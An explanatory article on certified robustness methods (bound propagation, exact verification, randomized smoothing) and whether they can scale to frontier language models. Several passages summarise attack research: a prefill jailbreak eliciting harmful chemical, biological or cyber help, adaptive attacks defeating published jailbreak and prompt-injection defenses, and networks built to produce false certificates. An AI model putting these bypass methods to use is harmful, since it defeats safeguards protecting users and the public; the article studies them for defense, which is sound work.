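# Can provable robustness methods keep pace with frontier language models?

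## What a robustness certificate proves and what keeping pace would mean

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an input, within a stated limit, can alter a machine-learning model's decision about that input. Since about 2017, researchers have developed methods for producing these certificates, mostly for image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "panda". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, are much bigger than those classifiers and fail under attack in similar ways. Whether certification can work for them depends on what a certificate proves and whether the methods improve as fast as the models.

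### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They changed each number in a digital photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and Google's classifier GoogLeNet then labelled the panda a gibbon. They explain that a network's scores depend on weighted sums of its inputs. If a sum has n inputs and the weights have average size m, an attacker who changes every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so with an average weight of 0.01, invisible changes of 0.007 shift the sum by about 10.5.

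Models still have this weakness twelve years later. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered portraits of ten public figures, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Grok 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other production models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases, even though the researchers had computed the changes on different, publicly available models.

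The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests when the researchers also wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text each time.

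### Why testing was not enough

For years, inventors of defenses mostly supported them by running known attacks and reporting that the attacks failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine such defenses from one leading conference. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, which an attacker uses to decide how to change each pixel. Misclassified images still existed within the same small distance of the original, but the standard attacks could not find them. Athalye and colleagues devised a way around each kind of spoiled gradient. When a component had no usable gradient, they used a smooth approximation of the component to calculate one. If a defense made random changes to the picture, they averaged the gradient over many of them. With these and a third technique, for very deep computations, they broke six of the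 seven defenses completely and the other one in part.

Researchers then began to demand adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defense, but this helped less than one might expect. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defenses, nearly all of which their own inventors had tested with adaptive attacks. The pattern has since repeated with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve defenses against jailbreaks and related attacks, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. One of the twelve, Spotlighting, marks trusted text with special delimiters. A benchmark's fixed list of attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but a search that kept revising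 the attack based on the results succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The people who ran these re-tests chose their targets, so the results do not make every tested defense worthless. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, still kept 47% accuracy under the 2018 attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Among recent language models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held under conditions in which those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. But such results show only that a defense withstood the attacks that were tried, within the testers' budgets. Because an attacker needs only one attack to work, a defender, as Athalye and colleagues wrote, "must show no attack can succeed".

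Attacks are also becoming easier to produce. Tramèr and colleagues thought that no program could do the tailoring an adaptive attack requires. A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) described a program that did some of it. On 10 of 24 defenses, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best standard tool. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break image defenses on their own.

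### What the proof covers

A certificate ends this cycle by ruling out all the permitted attacks at once. A classifier gives every possible label a score and returns the label with the highest one. Suppose "cat" scores 4.0 on some picture and the runner-up, "dog", scores 1.5, a margin of 2.5. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, frames the problem as finding the smallest margin that any permitted change can produce. If that minimum is above zero for every rival label, no permitted change can alter the answer, even one found by an attack nobody has invented yet.

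*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a quick method that starts from a limit on how fast the margin can change. If a margin of 2.5 can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance, no change to the input smaller than 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5 can bring it to zero. That 0.5 is the certified radius, the largest change the certificate covers, in a stated measure of distance.

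Three measures of distance are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one number, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line size of the whole change (the square root of the summed squares), and the ℓ0 distance is the number of positions changed. A change can be small by one measure and large by another. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, moving all 150,528 numbers in a picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031, an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2 and an ℓ0 distance of 150,528. Turning a single black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 each, so the same three distances are 1, about 1.7 and 3. Words can't be changed by fractions, so for text researchers usually count the words or characters that an attacker may change.

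The choice of distance and radius is part of the threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker is assumed to know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internal numbers, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Details of the threat model that look minor can determine how useful a guarantee is. For example, *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks, excludes attackers who write the opening of the model's answer. A proof built on that threat model could be correct and still not cover the attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

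Something similar has already happened with images. The Shadow Attack, which *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists as an attack on certified defenses, changes an image by far more than the certified radius while keeping it natural-looking to a person. The altered image can then receive its own certificate for the wrong label. The theorems still hold, because changes this large fall outside the threat model.

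A second gap separates the network in the proof from the network on the computer, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found exploitable errors in earlier certification programs and wrote one whose code they proved correct. Murray later got false certificates from that program too, by adding to a digit-reading network large constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors on a computer. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of those he found an image within the certified distance that the running network classified differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, got wrong results from every verifier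 they tested, using networks built to exploit details of computer arithmetic. The danger lies mainly with models that an attacker has supplied or tampered with. For three networks trained in the ordinary way, Murray's search found no false certificate at the usual radii.

### Three accuracies

Papers on robustness report three different percentages, and it is easy to confuse them. Take ten test images and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

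| Images | Label when unaltered | Strongest attack tried | Attempt at a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | correct | fails | succeeds |
| 5–6 | correct | fails | fails |
| 7–9 | correct | succeeds | fails |
| 10 | wrong | not needed | succeeds |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, here nine of ten, or 90%. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried, here images 1 to 6, or 60%. Certified accuracy is the share with both a correct label and a certificate, here images 1 to 4, or 40%. Image 10 does not count because its certificate proves that a wrong label will stay the same.

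The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%, because nobody knows whether images 5 and 6 are robust. If a better attack breaks image 5 next year, empirical robust accuracy drops to 50% and certified accuracy stays at 40%. If a better proof method then certifies image 6, certified accuracy also reaches 50%, so the true robust accuracy is exactly 50%. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that an empirical figure depends on the date of the test. It can only serve as an upper limit.

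### How strong and how general the guarantee is

A deterministic certificate proves with certainty that no attack exists within the radius. A probabilistic certificate carries a small chance of error, because the method estimates the model's behaviour from random samples. Li and colleagues give 99.9% as a typical confidence level. At that level, a method run on an input that is not robust will wrongly certify it at most once in a thousand runs, on average. That error rate is negligible for a single photograph, but it matters more when an attacker can submit the same bad input thousands of times and the method draws new samples each time.

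Certificates also differ in how many inputs they cover. Nearly all are local, meaning that they cover one input and its neighbourhood, so a certificate for one prompt to a language model would not cover the next prompt. Mangal and colleagues describe two ways to extend the use of local proofs. The first is to measure certified accuracy on a large test set, which estimates a lower bound on the model's average accuracy against any attacker who stays within the certified radius, provided that inputs with different true labels lie at least two radii apart. The second is to run the certifier on every input as it arrives and discard the answer if the proof fails. If the proof succeeds, an attacker who altered the input within the radius has not changed the model's answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

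A global proof covers all inputs in a region. Any useful classifier must switch from "cat" to "dog" somewhere, so the proof cannot require that the label never change. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a definition that limits the size of the change. For any two inputs in the region within ε of each other, a chosen output may differ by at most δ. Proving this requires reasoning about two runs of the network at once. The paper's 817 test problems come from small benchmarks such as handwritten digits and traffic signs. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a weaker, statistical guarantee over meaningful inputs.

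### Frontier models and the four measures

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026, the leading public ones include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Such models act as agents, which means they pursue a goal over many steps by reading files and web pages, running programs and sending messages. The evaluation nonprofit METR rates them by how long a person would need for the same task. That length doubled every four months in METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty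 and colleagues (2026), concludes that the abilities used in AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) judged another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Judgment lags behind, and none of the six models that Hong tested on Epoch's own work met the standard for its employees. A guarantee for such an agent would have to cover a long chain of actions, and an attacker may have written any web page or email that the model reads along the way. Hiding instructions in such material to turn the model against its user's wishes is called prompt injection.

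Four quantities show whether certification is keeping pace with these models. The first is the range of attacks covered, defined by the threat model and the radius. It might include a few altered pixels, a few added words, or any rewording. The second is the accuracy lost, which is the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model minus the certified accuracy of the certified one. If an ordinary network classified all ten of the test images above correctly, the loss would be 60 points, and 10 of those points would be lost even without an attacker. Measuring this loss matters because a model that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust but useless.

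The computation needed for one certificate, measured in computing time or runs of the model, varies enormously. Murray's check takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Mangal and colleagues cite methods that took up to five minutes per image on a small network and still left at least a fifth of the images undecided.

The fourth quantity is the size of the largest certified model relative to frontier models, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Certified models have reached billions of parameters, according to Murray's account of recent work. The size of frontier models is partly guesswork. Xu and colleagues tested ten language models, and the developers of all five closed ones had not disclosed their sizes. A method can improve any of the four quantities at the expense of the others, for instance by handling a larger network but shrinking the radius. Certification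 keeps pace if the size ratio does not fall, the range of attacks covered does not narrow, and neither the accuracy lost nor the computation per certificate grows.

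## Exact verification and bound propagation

The oldest certificates come from analysing the network's arithmetic. Exact verification finds the smallest margin that any permitted change to the input can produce. Bound propagation calculates a lower bound on that margin. This is much faster, but the bound may be too low to prove that a robust network is robust.

### Checking every case

Most networks in this research consist of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). Each neuron is therefore either on or off. For any fixed choice of which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming finds its minimum exactly.

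Take a network with one input x and two neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x)
- margin = h₁ − h₂ + 0.4

Suppose the original input is x = 0 and an attacker may change x to any value between −2 and 2. If both neurons are off, which happens when x is −1 or less, the margin is 0.4. If only the first is on, the margin is x + 1.4, which is at least 0.4 because x is then at least −1. If both are on, the margin is 1.4. The second neuron can't be on alone, since x would have to be both at most −1 and above 0. The smallest possible margin is 0.4, so the decision is robust.

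The number of patterns doubles with every neuron. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an exact verifier, and tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 neurons, but that allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy both logical and arithmetic conditions. It postpones splitting a neuron into its on and off cases until it has to. Even so, the original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers. Mixed-integer solvers take a similar approach. They give each neuron a variable that must be 0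 or 1, and discard a whole group of patterns once a bound rules out a violation in all of them.

Better engineering can't remove the difficulty altogether, because Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, and nobody has a method that solves every case of such a problem fast. One of the competition's benchmarks turns random logic formulas from 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, into ReLU networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with c + 2v hidden neurons, and a violating input exists exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast. Most computer scientists think that is impossible, although the question, known as P versus NP, is still open. Approximating the answer is hard too. Li and colleagues point out that, unless P = NP,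 no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius.

### Ranges and straight lines

Interval bound propagation replaces the cases with ranges. In the example, x lies between −2 and 2, so x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, h₁ between 0 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 2. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0 − 2 + 0.4 = −1.6, so the proof fails. But no single x gives both h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, because the first requires x to be −1 or less and the second requires x to be 2. The separate ranges leave out the fact that the two neurons share an input. In a real network, every neuron adds up the worst ends of hundreds of such ranges.

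Linear bounds keep part of the dependence. If a neuron's input z lies between l (negative) and u (positive), its output is never above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the outputs at the two ends. It is also never below the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example this gives h₂ ≤ 0.5x + 1 and, with α = 1, h₁ ≥ x + 1. Putting both into the margin gives at least

(x + 1) − (0.5x + 1) + 0.4 = 0.5x + 0.4,

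which is lowest at x = −2, where it equals −0.6. This beats the interval bound by a full point because some of the x terms cancel. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived bounds of this kind for training robust networks in 2018. In the same year CROWN, a method by Huan Zhang and colleagues, extended them to activation functions other than ReLU. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to get the best result. Here α = 0.5 makes the x terms cancel completely and raises the bound to −0.1.

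No choice of slope gives a better bound. The straight lines enclose each ReLU in a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains its graph. At x = −1, the second neuron's triangle allows h₂ = 0.5 although the real value is 0, which produces the −0.1. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier and showed that many published methods were versions of the same relaxation, so none could give tighter bounds than its exact solution. They used more than 22 years of processor time to compute that solution for image networks, and it closed little of the gap between existing bounds and the best attacks. To get past the barrier, a method has to treat several neurons together or split them into cases. Li and colleagues' survey lists methods that treat neurons together as reaching only CIFAR-10 networks, while plain linear bounds reached networks for Tiny ImageNet,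 a larger image set.

Branch and bound splits neurons into cases only where the bounds fail. Splitting the second neuron at x = 0 settles the example. When x is negative, h₂ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.4. When x is positive, both neurons are on and the margin is 1.4. This takes two cases instead of the four needed for full enumeration, and the saving can be enormous in large networks. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor. Such a search is exact for ReLU networks if it has unlimited time, but in practice it has a time limit and returns "unknown" when time runs out.

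### Training networks that are easier to prove

Bounds on ordinarily trained networks are usually too loose to certify anything useful, so researchers train networks to have tight ones. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is large when the correct label's score is low. With two labels, a common loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Certified training replaces the margin with its lower bound over all permitted changes.

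In the example, the interval bound of −1.6 gives a loss of 1.78, whereas the true worst margin of 0.4 would give 0.51. Training therefore penalises this network heavily although it is already robust. The loss falls if the weights shrink or if neurons stay on, or off, over the whole range, but both changes make the network less able to pick up fine detail, which is one reason clean accuracy drops. Accuracy would drop even with perfect bounds, because a robust network can't rely on faint patterns that help identify an object but that an attacker could erase.

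Newer methods sacrifice less accuracy. MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, combines the interval loss with the loss on an attacked copy of each image. Giving the interval loss less weight preserves more accuracy but leaves more work for branch and bound afterwards.

The table gives leading CIFAR-10 results for this family of methods, each beside the same network's clean accuracy. The 2018 figures are from Wong and colleagues at radius 2/255 and Sven Gowal and colleagues at 8/255. The 2020 figures are from Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev and from CROWN-IBP, which combines linear and interval bounds. De Palma and colleagues reported the 2024 figures, and the 2026 networks are from the competition report.

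| Year | Certified, 2/255 | Clean | Certified, 8/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 53.9% | 68.3% | 32.0% | 49.5% |
| 2020 | 60.5% | 78.4% | 33.1% | 46.0% |
| 2024 | 63.8% | 80.1% | 35.4% | 53.4% |
| 2026 | 66.0% | 83.5% | 35.5% | 57.2% |

Certified accuracy at radius 2/255 rose 12 points in eight years, with more than half of that gain made by 2020. At 8/255 it rose 3.5 points. Ordinary classifiers now label more than 99% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so certified accuracy is still at least 33 points lower at 2/255 and 63 points lower at 8/255. Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant do better at 8/255, so *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) excludes that setting from its comparison.

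These gains haven't come from larger models. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a seven-layer convolutional network to match other recent work, and so does the competition report. When Konstantin Kaulen, who trained the 2026 networks, tried a wider version at 2/255, clean accuracy rose to 85.4% but certified accuracy fell to 60.3%. Part of the fall may be due to limited computing time. After 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN had not decided 1,433 of the 10,000 test images, so the certified figure could be up to 14 points too low. Undecided cases alone took about 35 days of running time across the six networks Kaulen tested.

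### The size of networks in the yearly competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run since 2020. Its organisers run every program on cloud machines of equal cost, award 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, and deduct 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first in the main part of the 2026 edition. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, although some of these problems had once taken days.

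Verifiers have improved greatly on small networks, but the largest network in the competition hasn't grown in four years. In 2026 it was still VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters whose benchmark dates from 2022. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let the attacker change only a single pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input numbers. On a Tiny ImageNet classifier with 3.6 million parameters, where the attacker can change the whole picture, the same program found 139 proofs and 38 counterexamples in 200 attempts.

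AI may speed up the writing of verifiers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner. It relies mostly on known techniques and proved 16 of the 18 VGG16 properties. This shows that AI can produce a competitive verifier quickly, but not that it can find a way to verify much larger networks.

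### Transformers

Language models are transformers, and their central operation, attention, is harder to bound than a ReLU. A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention multiplies lists derived from these embeddings to get a score for each pair of tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses them to average another set of lists.

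Multiplication is a problem because both factors are uncertain. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts their product between −1 and 1, even if the numbers are always equal and their product must lie between 0 and 1. Bounding the weights separately causes a similar loss of precision. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights that sum to 1 and lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both equal 0.5, but the third would then have to be zero, which is below its minimum of 0.2. A verifier that accounts for the sum can show that the second weight is always at least 0.2 below the first.

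Error compounds with depth because each layer starts from ranges that earlier layers have already widened. If every layer made the ranges 50% too wide, they would be about 130 times too wide after 12 layers. Verifiers can reduce this error by recording how quantities depend on each other, but the record grows with every layer. Zhang and colleagues describe one precise method of this kind as unworkable at the scale of BERT, a language model from 2018. Memory also limits the simpler methods, because the usual programs must fit all of a network's weights and bounds on one processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques from the training of large models to spread the weights and bounds over several processors. This eases the memory limit but does not make the bounds tighter.

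Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published the first linear bounds for transformers in 2020, for sentiment classifiers of up to three layers against an attacker who altered the embeddings of one or two words. A year later, DeepT, by Gregory Bonaert and colleagues, certified radii on average 28 times larger by representing the possible values as zonotopes, shapes that record some of the dependence between numbers. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found the tightest possible bound on softmax given only the ranges of the scores, so any further improvement has to use information about how the scores vary together. They tested it on attention models for small images.

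The transformers in VNN-COMP are also tiny. Two image classifiers, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, classify about 60% of clean images correctly. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties in a set that excludes the easiest ones. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this benchmark contains few cases with counterexamples, so a faulty verifier may go undetected. On a set of ordinary image networks, ACT settled only a quarter of the problems, while α,β-CROWN settled 80%.

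Zhang and colleagues worked with much larger models, versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Many of the properties they certify are internal, such as part of an attention layer continuing to give the most weight to the same token. On the larger model, they certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks and random sampling failed to break 90.9%. Each sample took about 45 minutes. Results that span several layers also depend on an error term estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but this is weaker than a deterministic proof.

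The changes covered are also extremely small. The usual reason for certifying a radius around an embedding, given in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), is that the certificate then covers every synonym whose embedding lies inside. But the radii Zhang and colleagues use for calibration are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so a certificate that small doesn't cover replacing even one word.

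In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study newer models one layer at a time because verifiers do not yet scale to the whole model. They ask whether the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a layer match its real behaviour. In their tests, replacing one word with a synonym changed the underlying model's predicted next token in 21% of cases. Tighter bounds would not help with those inputs, since the prediction isn't robust.

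One way around the size problem is to verify only a small classifier that reads a language model's embeddings. A VNN-COMP benchmark called safeNLP does this with a classifier of about 4,000 parameters for two tasks, one of which is recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The verifier checks every point in a box drawn around the embeddings of reworded versions of a sentence. The two best programs settled all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the model that produces the embeddings, so the embedding of a rewording that wasn't used to draw the box could fall outside it.

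### Sound, complete and tractable

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for checking whether AI systems behave as intended on all inputs can be sound, complete and tractable at the same time. A sound procedure never approves a bad system, a complete one approves every good system, and a tractable one finishes in a time that grows only polynomially with the system's size.

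Part of the argument is that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable for all of them. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem (1953) makes the question undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always answer it. Agarwal notes that deployed language models fall outside this class because their context and numerical precision are finite.

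Agarwal's separate statistical argument is weaker. It is that a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, and a good and a bad system might agree on all of them. The example is a system that outputs 1 whenever x is above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. The argument holds for a verifier that sees only the outputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05. Bound propagation likewise uses the network's weights, and a single calculation covers infinitely many inputs, as it did for every x between −2 and 2 above. The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, but only the first argument supports it.

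In an experiment in the same paper, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. Interval bounds certified a property on boxes covering up to 49% of the intended region but failed on boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the failure shows how loose interval bounds are and is only weak evidence about what can be proved. The network's 32 ReLUs can divide the input plane into at most 529 linear pieces, few enough for an exact solver to check them all.

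The trilemma rules out a universal verifier that is always right and always fast, but a proof about one particular network may still be possible, and a developer who controls the training can choose a network that is easy to check. Developers can verify small components such as the ACAS Xu networks exactly if they accept a long worst-case running time. For larger networks, a verifier can stay sound and fast by covering a limited region and sometimes returning "unknown". Agarwal observes that ensuring this region matches the inputs a system will receive may be harder than the verification. The remaining option is to accept a probabilistic certificate.

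## Randomized smoothing of image classifiers

Randomized smoothing produces probabilistic certificates without analysing the inside of a network. It adds different random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each and returns the label with the most votes. Because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, the change can shift the vote only slightly, and there is a mathematical limit on the size of that shift. In 2019 Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues used smoothing to produce the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that no other certification method could then handle. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the exact limit for Gaussian noise.

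### From votes to a radius

Gaussian noise adds to every number in the picture its own random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise. Cohen and colleagues call the original network the base model and certify a picture in four steps:

1. Run the base model on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label, say "panda", as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the "panda" answers. Suppose there are 90,000.
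3. Calculate a lower bound p on the share of "panda" answers that an unlimited number of copies would give. At 99.9% confidence, 90,000 out of 100,000 gives p = 0.897.
4. If p is above 0.5, issue a certificate with radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into z. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, noise with σ = 0.5 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 × 1.265 ≈ 0.63. That covers an attacker who changes 100 of the picture's numbers by 16 steps each on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The noise moves a picture of 150,528 numbers by an ℓ2 distance of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius.

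The certificate covers the vote, not the base model, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run a vote for every answer. A smaller vote is enough when the user needs only the label. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, a prediction with 100 noisy copies of the image took 0.15 seconds and 65% of the labels were right, but the program abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also exploit abstention, because a change just inside the certified radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that the program often abstains.

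### Why the formula holds

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ of ℓ2 length r to the picture x. The noisy copies are then centred on x + δ instead of x. The only known fact about the base model is that it classifies at least a share p of the copies centred on x as "panda". The proof therefore assumes the worst base model consistent with that fact, the one that loses the most "panda" votes when the centre moves.

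Any noisy picture z can arise from either centre. It is more likely under the new centre than under the old one by the factor

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ).

Here δ·(z − x) measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and nothing else about z affects the factor. The worst model must answer "panda" on a share p of the original copies, so it does this where the factor is lowest, because those votes will count least after the move. Any other model with the same share answers "panda" on some pictures with a higher factor, and so keeps more of its votes. The worst model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "panda" on the near side and another label beyond it. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests.

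In any single direction, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a flat boundary has a share p of the copies on the same side as x, it lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the picture by r towards the boundary reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a change of length 0.4 lowers the "panda" share from 89.7% to Φ(1.265 − 0.8), or about 68%, so "panda" still wins. The share falls to 50% when r is 0.63, which is the certified radius.

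Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote share alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the model with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond σΦ⁻¹(p). Most networks are more robust than this worst case, but the vote share isn't enough to determine by how much.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof. It shows that Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input, a bound called its Lipschitz constant. A tied vote corresponds to zero, so dividing 1.265 by this limit gives 0.63 again, the same step as in Murray's margin check. Neither proof depends on the network's size or design, so the method works for any model that accepts queries. Researchers have adapted it to language models by deleting or replacing words instead of adding Gaussian noise.

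### How sampling limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that p is 1. The chance that all n copies get the same label is pⁿ. With an allowed error rate of α, a certifier can rule out only values of p for which this chance is below α, so the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, this gives the following limits.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
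| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ |

At the bottom of the table, ten times the computation increases the radius by about half a σ. A radius of 6σ would take roughly seven billion copies. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to process 100,000 copies on one graphics processor, so at their speed one such certificate would take about three months. Certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's standard test collection with 100,000 copies each takes over 1,500 processor-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026).

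The alternative is stronger noise, which lowers accuracy. As σ rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1.0, the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers fell from 67% to 57% to 44%. The weakest noise gave the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but no images could be certified at radius 1.0 because the largest possible radius at that noise level is 3.8 × 0.25 = 0.95.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates for ImageNet, argues that a false-certificate rate of even 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower rate requires many more samples. The second claim is too strong when the vote is unanimous, because doubling the number of samples n keeps the bound α^(1/n) the same when the false-certificate rate α falls from one in a thousand to one in a million. The thousands of model runs that each certificate requires are a more serious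 obstacle.

Recent work tries to reduce that number. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network and reports nearly ten times faster certification. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that require less computation but whose guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs rather than for each input.

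### ImageNet results up to 2022

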